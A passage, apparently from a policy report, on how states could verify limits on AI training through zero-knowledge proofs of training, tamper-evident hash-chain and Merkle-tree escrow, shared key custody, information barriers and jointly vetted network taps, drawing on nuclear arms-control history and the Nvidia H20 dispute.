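Checking a few random points is enough because two different straight lines cross at most once. If an honest computation corresponds to one line and a false one to another, a checker who picks one of two billion points at random has at most a one in two billion chance of accepting the false one. Real proofs use more complicated curves, which can cross a few more times, but the chance of error is still tiny.

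The developer can also derive the random points from a hash of its own commitments. It can then send the finished proof as a file without first exchanging messages with the checker.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the training examples and gradients and reveals only hashes, the agreed budgets and whether the developer kept to the policy. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, most such proofs reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the procedure private too.

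### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but making one is slow. This is partly because AI chips are designed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and partly because the developer has to account for every intermediate value (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the proving software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, one layer at a time.

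*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. The table gives more recent figures, most of them collected by Xia and colleagues. The systems ran with different settings, so the comparison is rough.

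| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) through a finished model | 13 billion | 13 minutes | One A100 chip |
| Answers from a finished model | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token | One H100 chip |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 chip |
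| A finished model's score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | One A100 chip |
| The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 chip |

The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of the 29-day run in the earlier examples would take all 100,000 chips almost 80 years. Ordinary training is harder to prove because it changes all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000.

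Researchers have therefore looked for something that takes less computation to prove than the whole training process. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base their proof on how close the finished model is to an optimum. Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on a test. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the result without showing the weights. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof doesn't show how long that was, so it could support a treaty on what models may do but not one on how much compute they may use.

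### Proving a sample of the steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining zero-knowledge proofs with random sampling. During training, the developer publishes hashes of its intermediate results. The auditor later picks a step, and the developer repeats it on its own chips. The developer then proves, without showing the model to outsiders, that the results match the hashes and follow from one another.

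Most of the work is checking multiplications of large tables of numbers, called matrices. The design checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries in each large result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. Another way to check that A × B = C is to pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes on the order of n² multiplications, instead of n³ to redo the full calculation. But this test needs exact arithmetic, and rounding on AI chips would make honestly computed results fail.

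The table shows what they expect proofs to cost for a model with 405 billion weights, on 1,024 chips.

| What the auditor asks for | Proving time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers, in one direction | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

A mixture of more than 10,000 such requests would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. The mixture includes only ten full steps. If the developer cheated in 1% of the training steps, those ten alone would catch it less than 10% of the time. But proving 300 full steps would cost only about $4.2 million. The developer would also have to pay for repeatable arithmetic and hashing, at an estimated 2% to 10% of the training cost.

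These are mostly estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full gradient calculation in the arithmetic AI chips use, even for a model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of the plan and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign it. In June 2026 they expected a working proof of concept to take about three years. That proof of concept wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights at a time, all of which are common at the leading companies.

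The design also relies on network taps in the data centre, because without independent evidence a developer could invent consistent records of a computation that never took place.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for re-running work in the sealed room, once they are good enough.

### Runs that nobody declares

Transcripts and proofs cover only the training runs a state declares, so a valid proof about one model doesn't rule out a forbidden run in another building.

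Compute accounting can narrow this gap at known sites. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips, proves training runs that account for 40% of their time, and says the other 60% was spent answering users' questions. The verifying state would have to check that inference too, because the unproven time is equivalent to 60,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 48 days. Proofs of inference are becoming faster, as the table of costs shows, but a large company would need them for a great deal of text.

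A training transcript records the number of operations a run needed but not the chip-hours it took. The state that trained the model could therefore overstate the chip-hours and use the extra time for other work. To detect this, the verifying state needs its own estimate of how efficiently the chips could have run the training, or a separate record such as a certificate signed by each chip.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data centre's work is "compartmental", as inference naturally is and the training of leading models cannot be. A state could then show that a site was not training such a model, without revealing what the site was doing. But this works only for data centres the verifying state knows about.

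### Sending proofs to a hostile state

At stage 1, developers can keep producing transcripts and proofs for familiar kinds of training. When they adopt a new training method, the two sides have to agree on how to check it, but talks have stopped.

After stage 2, the inspectors have left, so nobody can protect the computers used for re-running if they are in the host's country. If they are in a neutral country, the host can still send its records there, but the checkpoints at both ends of 300 segments would fill nearly 500 terabytes, or about 25 large hard drives, and would contain the model itself. The network taps are also unguarded, so even a valid proof is weaker evidence that the declared chips did the declared work.

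Zero-knowledge proofs have their greatest advantage at stage 3. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their proof to be about 200 kilobytes, however many steps it covers. A diplomat could carry it to a neutral embassy on a memory card, or on about 90 printed pages. The verifying state also wouldn't need a link to send its random choices if the two sides had agreed beforehand to take them from a public source, as *SciCheck* does. Neutral governments could check the proof themselves, which they can rarely do with intelligence.

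Proofs that have already arrived remain valid at stage 4, even if the host destroys its records, because checking them requires nothing more from the host. They do not cover later training.

All of this depends on the inspected state choosing to send a proof, which it might do to calm a rival threatening to abandon the treaty. A proof is most useful against an accusation about a particular model, since the state can clear itself without admitting inspectors. It can't refute a charge that another training run took place elsewhere, just as China could not prove that it had not set off a small explosion at Lop Nor.

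## Tamper-evident logs and escrowed records for later checking

A host that refuses to show its records today may agree to show them in two years, once relations have recovered. If the host sent out a hash of the records when it made them, they are tamper-evident. The host can still edit them, but the verifying state can detect any changes once it sees them.

### Hash chains

Suppose the host closes its log at midnight and computes a hash of that day's entries, d. It then hashes d together with the previous day's result:

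h(today) = H(h(yesterday), d(today))

Each day, the host uses a public hash function to combine a digest of that day's log with the previous day's hash. If the host later changes one line in the log for 3 March, the digest for that day changes, and so does every hash from that day on. A verifying state that holds only the hash for 30 June can therefore detect a change to any earlier day.

To check the log for 3 March against the June value, the verifying state needs that log, the chain value for 2 March and the 119 daily hashes that follow. That is a small amount of data for a few months of daily logs, but if the chain linked a million separate records, checking one would take half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

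### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes single records much cheaper to check. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each of which writes ten records a day about its work. The host turns the day's million records into one hash as follows:

1. It adds a random number to each record and hashes the result. Blank entries bring the total to 1,048,576, which is 2^20.
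2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. That takes 20 rounds.

To show that a record was in the log, the host hands over the record, its random number and the 20 hashes that were paired with it on the way up, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The checker hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and continues to the top. If the final value equals the root, the record was in the log when the host computed the root.

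The other million records stay secret, because the checker sees only hashes of them. The hashes for a random check of 300 records would take up 192 kilobytes. Even a tree with a billion records needs only 30 hashes for each record checked.

### One root a day

The records can stay in the host's country, but the latest chain value, computed with that day's root as d, has to leave each day. It is 32 bytes long, or 64 characters in hexadecimal.

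At stage 3 the host could still hand those characters to a neutral embassy, print them in a newspaper or broadcast them by radio. A Morse operator sending 20 words a minute could transmit them in less than a minute. In 1995 the American company Surety began publishing a hash in The New York Times every week so that its customers could prove how old their documents were.

If a broadcast fails, the next day's value covers the missing day as well, so the verifying state loses nothing permanently. But the host can rewrite everything logged since the last value an outsider received. A host that stays silent for six months can invent a consistent log for that whole period.

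Publishing the value widely also prevents the host from keeping two logs and sending a different value to each foreign government. If the host signs both values, the two signatures together prove that it cheated.

A host could even continue without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a state could show on its own initiative that it was limiting its deployed missiles. The state makes a cryptographically protected declaration, silos are selected using public random numbers, and satellite images show whether those silos are empty. A government could do much the same with data centres it said it had switched off, and anyone with access to infrared images could check the sites for heat.

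### The 2019 escrow proposal

Arms-control negotiators have long had trouble with declarations. The United States wanted North Korea to list all its nuclear sites and weapons at the start of any disarmament process, which would have given the United States a list of targets if the talks then collapsed. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe had already looked for ways to get reluctant states to commit early to a count of their warheads. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a complete design for North Korea.

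The design divides the map into a grid with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. In North Korea that makes rectangles of about 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres and 151,200 grid points. Each point has its own entry in a Merkle tree, where the government commits either to a description of the site there or to a statement that there is none. The government publishes only the root of the tree. The researchers expected 100 to 200 real sites, so nearly all the entries would be empty, but outsiders could not tell which.

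Each description has layers that the government can open at different times. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status. It also contains a hash of an inner layer, which lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and which the government might open just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which shows that the government wrote the entry after receiving the number. The root's publication date shows that the government wrote it before then.

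The chance of finding false entries early depends heavily on who chooses the order in which entries are opened. Suppose 5 of 150 declared sites have false entries. If inspectors choose 30 sites at random, they have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five, but a government that chooses the order can leave all five until last. Philippe and colleagues recognise that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known.

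The government would update the escrow periodically, and each signed commitment would include a hash of the previous one. This hash chain would commit the government to its whole history of declarations.

### Escrow for chips and training logs

The same grid over China would have about 8 million points, and opening one would take 24 hashes. The outer layer could record whether there were AI chips at that point, the next could give their number and type, and the innermost could list serial numbers. Satellites can already find most of the largest data centres, so the host would reveal little by declaring those openly. Escrow is more useful for chip counts, military sites and the small buildings that satellites miss.

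A state might also prove facts about the whole register without opening any entry. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads and show that a state is within a treaty's limits. A state could use the same method to prove that its chip entries add up to no more than an agreed total.

The host could open a training log in stages, perhaps starting with the number of chip-hours spent on training, on answering users and on other work. If those totals raised questions, it could open the entries for particular jobs, and only then the training transcripts needed to repeat part of a run. If relations stalled after any of these steps, the rest of the log would stay closed.

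### Who keeps the records

A root is useless unless the records it commits to survive. The host can keep them in a sealed room, or encrypt them and send copies abroad. A million 500-byte records a day come to about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on a portable drive. The checkpoints in a training transcript are far larger and contain the model itself, so the host would probably keep those at home and send only their hashes.

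States that send encrypted copies to a neutral state must decide who should have the key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key between several holders. To share the secret number 7 between three holders so that any two can recover it, the owner picks another number at random, say 3, and adds it to 7 once, twice and three times. The holders receive 10, 13 and 16. The first two can subtract 10 from 13 to get 3, then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. On a graph, the three numbers lie on a straight line that starts at the secret. A holder with only the 10 can't tell what the secret is, because a line through that one point could start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers, and curves instead of lines when they need three or more holders to agree.

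| Who keeps the records | Who could read them early | Who could destroy them | Prospects at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host, under seal | Nobody outside the host | The host, at any time | Probably lost |
| One neutral state that also has the key | That state, or anyone who hacks it | That state, by choice or under pressure | Good if the state stays neutral |
| Five states with a copy each, any three of which can rebuild the key | Any three acting together | Whoever removes all five copies or three of the key shares | Good if three of the five are willing |

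If any three of the five holders can open the host's records without its permission, the host has to trust that no three will ever side with its rival. If every opening also needs a share that the host keeps, the host can block any opening that would embarrass it. A possible compromise is to let three holders open the short job records without the host's share, while the host keeps a veto over anything that contains model weights or code.

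The holders also need to know they haven't been given gibberish, since an encrypted file looks random whatever it contains. While relations are good, they could pick a few files from each delivery and have the host decrypt them and match them to the published root.

### False, incomplete and missing records

Like any commitment, a chain or tree can hold false records, but a dishonest host has to choose its lies before it knows what satellites, intercepted messages or former employees will reveal. Suppose the host logs 3 May as a normal day of answering users' questions, and the verifying state learns a year later that the site had no electricity that day. The host can no longer change the entry to fit.

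A host that has expelled the inspectors can invent records more safely because nobody is comparing them with the machines. Logs from before stage 2 are therefore stronger evidence than later ones, even if every root arrived on time. Certificates signed by the chips would reduce the difference as long as the chips' keys stayed secret.

Completeness is harder to verify, but Philippe and colleagues combine the grid with challenge inspections to help check it. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that entry. If the entry lists the site, both sides can wait for a later inspection. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden is going on there.

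After inspectors have left, the host can still open the entry for a site, but nobody can visit the site to check it. An entry that denies the existence of a building in plain view would be a clear violation, but the use of an ordinary-looking warehouse would stay in dispute. Asking about a building also reveals to the host that its rival is watching it, so intelligence agencies may be reluctant to ask.

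The host can also destroy records and claim they were lost in a fire. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but a state might really have had a fire. The verifying state could instead treat all the chip time covered by missing records as possible forbidden work. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 8% of a year's chip time. If 2% of the records are missing and the rest prove accurate, the gap is too small to hide such a run. If 10% are missing, the gap could hide one, and the host would need to account for it.

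South Africa is only a partial precedent for checking this late, because it wanted international inspectors to succeed. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons and shredded most of the design papers before it disclosed them in 1993. The inspectors could still test its account of how much weapons material it had made, because it had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant.

### Cryptography that has to last for decades

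Escrowed records may have to stay secret and unaltered for twenty years or more, and in 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack, which cuts the work of recovering a private key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the American standards process.

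Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, but December's news was about cryptographic methods already in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some used to sign software. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them.

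How much this matters for an escrow depends on which part of it fails.

Hashes look the safest. *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) still recommends the SHA-2 family, which dates from 2001, although every recommendation for public-key methods such as signatures has changed since 2018. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) explains that public-key methods rest on tidy mathematical structures that an attacker may learn to exploit, whereas designers of hash functions try to leave no structure. Aumasson designs hash functions and made this forecast before the December announcement, but the results so far fit it. Anthropic's model improved attacks on SHA-1, an older function that was already broken, by less than a factor of ten.

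Aumasson makes an exception for hash functions such as Poseidon, which have a simple algebraic form so that zero-knowledge proofs can handle them with little computation. A state that uses one of these to prove facts about its chip register would be wise to publish a second root made with SHA-2.

Philippe and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which each side chooses a hash function it trusts and the escrow combines the two, most simply by publishing both hashes side by side. Nobody can then substitute a false record without breaking both functions, but the proof for one record among a million grows from 640 to 1,280 bytes. If one function begins to look weak, the host can commit to its old records again with a new function.

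Weak signatures are a bigger worry, because a host could disown an embarrassing root by claiming someone forged the signature. Dated copies in neutral archives would counter that claim, since a forger in 2040 can't add a root to a newspaper printed in 2027.

Encrypted copies abroad are the most exposed. Unlike a 32-byte hash, an encrypted copy contains the whole 500-megabyte log, so anyone who steals it can keep it until there is a way to read it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. The host can't re-encrypt a stolen copy, but it can lower the risk by using an established cipher with a single secret key and delivering the key shares by hand, which avoids public-key methods.

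The post-quantum standards aren't beyond doubt either. On 30 November a panel of cryptographers reviewed a new attack that Anthropic's model had found on the mathematics behind two of them. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel judged that breaking even the weakest versions was infeasible, since it would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. But it expected the attack to improve, and advised combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and keeping each one easy to replace. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the NSA's advice likewise put as much weight on being able to replace an algorithm as on its strength. Two states that have stopped talking can't agree on a new algorithm, so a treaty should name replacements in advance.

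### Would later exposure deter a cheat?

A government deciding whether to cheat will compare what it might gain now with what it might lose when someone opens the records. Let p be the chance that a forbidden model gives it a decisive lead, and G the value of that lead. If the attempt fails, there is a chance q that relations recover and the records expose it, at a cost of L. A state with a decisive lead would never have to open anything, so cheating pays if

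p × G > (1 − p) × q × L

With q at 50%, the cost of exposure has to be at least this large to deter:

| Chance of a decisive lead | Cost of exposure needed, as a multiple of the lead's value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 6 |
| 90% | 18 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for any q. Later exposure can deter a government that thinks a decisive lead is unlikely, but does almost nothing to deter one that is confident of winning. The host can also influence q by refusing to open its records or by burning them.

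An automatic penalty would help in theory. Some researchers have suggested "smart treaties", programs that would hold a deposit from each state and pay it out after a violation. But *Smart treaties* (2025) concludes that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted party would still have to arbitrate. Also, no deposit is likely to match the value of a decisive lead.

Delayed checking is more likely to work against slow, modest cheating, such as exceeding a limit by a few per cent every month, because the gain is small and the evidence accumulates. It also gives an honest state a way back into the treaty. When inspectors return, a complete log that was locked each day and matches the satellite images could remove much of the suspicion that would remain after a recount of the chips. That opportunity may come suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence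 that a severe threat can lead rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

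## Fear of espionage and information barriers

Sealed records let a host delay disclosure, but a verifying state that wants an answer now has to examine something the host would rather keep hidden. Even a host that complies with the treaty has good reason to refuse, because an enemy could use whatever an inspector learns. An information barrier is a device or procedure meant to avoid this problem by examining secret material and releasing only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

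### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control. For an agreement to work, monitoring has to reveal enough that the verifying state would probably catch cheating, but not so much that the verifying state gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, and both sides keep arming even though an agreement would leave them better off.

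Their model gives an exact condition for the first requirement. In each period, a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Cheating costs k, and success is worth G more to the cheat than a collapsed agreement would be. S is the total value the two sides save by having the agreement. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold if

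[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose by being exposed, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, τ must be at least one third. If satellites and spies would detect a cheat only 20% of the time, the verifying state needs inspectors as well. But if inspectors would learn enough to make an attack succeed, the verifying state might accept the access and then attack. The host can foresee this, so it refuses access.

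The arms talks between the world wars fit the model well. The great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies could count such large ships during the years they took to build. They never agreed on aircraft, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few weapons it had in stock, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

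Large data centres, like battleships, can be counted from outside, so states could limit their number with little risk to their secrets. But training, like aircraft production, is hard to monitor from outside, and verifying a limit on it requires a person or device inside the building.

Coe and Vaynman probably give politics too little weight. They think domestic quarrels over verification are difficult mainly because the trade-off is severe. But some governments don't want an agreement, and the Reagan administration's use of doubts about seismology suggests complaints about verification can be an excuse.

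### Why AI makes the problem worse

An inspector can't carry a missile out of a factory, but could carry out a copy of an AI model, because a model is a file. The 405-billion-weight model in the earlier examples would fit on one portable drive, and a thief who copied it would have the product of a very expensive training run. The owner might never notice, because the original would still be in place.

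A register of data centres is also a list of targets. Satellites can already find most large sites, but an inspector could report which ones hold the best chips and which transformer or cooling plant each depends on.

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An inspector could then visit a data centre without seeing a military base.

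Hostility makes the same information more dangerous, because the state receiving it is more likely to attack. Iraq is the clearest case in Coe and Vaynman's study. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes and also guarded his life. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

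### Soviet objections to inspection

Soviet leaders complained of espionage from early in the Cold War. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, Nikita Khrushchev called the idea a spying scheme. In a 1959 disarmament proposal at the United Nations, the Soviet Union accepted that inspections were necessary but said they would also reveal information harmful to security.

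This was more than an excuse. The United States published a great deal about itself, while the Soviet Union kept the number and location of its weapons secret. Around 1960 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared, so even honest inspections would have shown the United States how weak it was and where to aim. The United States thought its openness already put it at a disadvantage, and it wanted inspections to correct that.

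American officials also feared espionage by Soviet inspectors. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In the early 1980s, during the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators refused, believing that Americans would use the inspections to discover the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either.

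Two changes made the 1987 treaty possible. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. The United States reduced its demand for close inspection of missile production to one plant. A sensor there would act as a simple information barrier, showing whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

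### China's questions for Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way to enter or control a device. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, and the US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

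The regulator's reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. According to TRT World, the regulator relied on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It published no evidence of a back door in any H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a backdoor would help hackers, since anyone who found it could use it. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because of the built-in access. Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to run, but not controls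 built permanently into the chip.

Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences quoted by Chinascope, said that Nvidia had offered no technical evidence and that building trust would take audits, code reviews or checks by a third party. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily asked for "convincing security proofs" (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*). By 12 August, Chinese authorities had told a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)).

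Both sides had other motives. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. Still, the worry was reasonable, because a buyer can't see inside a chip and the manufacturer can't easily prove that nothing is hidden there.

A verification treaty would ask China to accept openly much of what it suspected Nvidia of doing in secret. The devices would be partly foreign and would report on Chinese chips, and under a licensing scheme they could stop those chips from working, so Chinese engineers would have to help design the devices. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong thinks Beijing can't separate a testing system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. But Dong rejects the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating, and wants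 scientists from both countries to build the technical tools while trust is still scarce. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, likewise discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust.

### Red and green lights for warheads

Nuclear scientists have worked on information barriers for decades. An inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead before the host dismantles it. A radiation detector can help, but its full reading would also reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier encloses the detector and a simple computer in a box that shows only a green or red light.

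From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied information barriers in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were made. The device would check a few agreed attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether there was more than a minimum amount. The three parties made good technical progress, but neither country put its material under the system. Attributes are fairly easy to imitate, since a plain lump of plutonium with the right isotopes and mass would pass.

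Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and British staff playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Scientists from the two countries also jointly built an information barrier simple enough for both to examine. The project showed that a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such work. However, Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had much reason to sabotage the barrier.

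In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret at all. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host prepares two identical sets of detectors that count neutrons by forming tiny bubbles. It secretly loads each detector with some bubbles in advance, so that the pattern is the negative of the one a genuine warhead would produce.
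2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
3. The two sides send neutrons through both objects.
4. The inspectors count the bubbles.

Suppose one detector starts with 3,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead adds about 2,000. Another starts with 4,000, and the warhead adds about 1,000 because more material is in the way. Every detector finishes at about 5,000, a result the inspectors could have predicted without knowing anything about the warhead. If the item is a fake, some of the totals will be wrong.

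The host could try to cheat by loading one set to suit the fake. But there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will put that set behind the genuine warhead, where it would give the wrong totals. The host's chance of getting away with this ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors could tell steel from aluminium without revealing the arrangement. The detectors contained no electronics, so there was no software for either side to corrupt. But if someone positions an honest host's warhead badly, the totals no longer cancel out, and the result reveals part of the warhead's shape.

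### Two sides that must trust one box

The host has to be sure that an information barrier lets no secrets out, and the visitor has to be sure that its green light is genuine. Each distrusts any equipment the other has handled in private. A visitor's box might contain a hidden transmitter, so the host will want to examine it before use and may refuse to let it leave afterwards. A host left alone with the box overnight might rig it to show green every time.

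For AI, the same problem arises with the network taps and sensors attached to chips. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet these devices extensively and constrain what they can do. A sensible procedure would have four steps:

1. Engineers from both sides agree on a complete design, as simple as possible.
2. A factory makes more devices than the treaty needs while both sides watch.
3. Each side picks some at random and takes them apart to compare them with the design.
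4. The two sides seal the remaining devices and install them together.

The third step is still difficult for a modern chip. Baker and colleagues list checking that a scanned chip matches the design file it was supposedly made from as an open problem.

Random teardown protects the visitor much better than the host. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips needs 1,000 taps, one for every hundred chips, and the factory makes 1,050. To hide a run of 10^26 operations over a year, the host would need about 8% of the chips, and so about 80 rigged taps. If the visitor takes apart 50 of the 1,050 at random, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one rigged tap. But a spy might need only one leaking tap, and taking 50 apart would have less than a 5% chance of finding it.

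The host therefore needs to limit the data that can leave the building, whatever is inside the taps. The table shows how long different secrets would take to send out at one kilobit a second. Cankaya hopes to keep hidden channels below that rate, give or take a few kilobits.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a building, to within 100 metres | 36 bits | 0.04 seconds |
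| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds |
| Ten pages describing a training method | 240,000 bits | 4 minutes |
| A model with a trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion bits | 250 years |

A slow channel protects the model but not smaller secrets. To protect those, the host has to know what every outgoing message should contain. In Cankaya's design, the host can recompute each hash, so the verifying state's device cannot add a message of its own.

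Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if inspectors can choose the questions, because 36 well-chosen questions could locate a building. The treaty should therefore fix the questions, and the programs that answer them, in advance.

### Trusted clusters

A trusted cluster is a small computing facility that both sides guard. The host brings its encrypted records there, an agreed program checks them, and only the answer leaves. Both sides can then wipe or destroy the storage. The cluster might repeat part of a training run or test whether a model can help design a weapon.

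The cluster's main advantage is its small size. Two teams of guards could watch every chip and cable in a room with 1,000 chips, but they could not do so in a data centre with 100,000. Like a proof of training, however, the cluster can show only what a program did with the records it received, so the verifying state still needs taps or earlier commitments.

The cluster also needs chips that both sides trust, and China will not trust a delivery chosen by Nvidia, nor the United States one chosen by Huawei. Both sides could buy ordinary chips at random from dealers in several countries, but this would not reveal a back door built into every chip of that model. Cankaya's sealed room has three sets of computers, so it does not depend on any one supplier.

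If the cluster is in the host's country, the host's models never cross a border, but the host gets the whole building once it expels the inspectors. Harack and colleagues also consider a data centre in a neutral country. A cluster there could keep running after relations break down, but the host would have to send its most valuable files abroad and trust the neutral state to keep spies out. Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both sides trust it, and the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq, which shows how easily such trust can be misplaced.

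### What to build before a crisis

All the physical parts have to be in place before either side expects a war, because after that neither will let the other's engineers take apart its devices or stand guard in its server rooms. By then the two sides also need to have agreed on what a mismatch means and practised with deliberate errors, as Britain and Norway did with their imaginary warheads. Programs for proving facts about training can be added later, because a host can run them without admitting anybody, but they depend on taps already in place.

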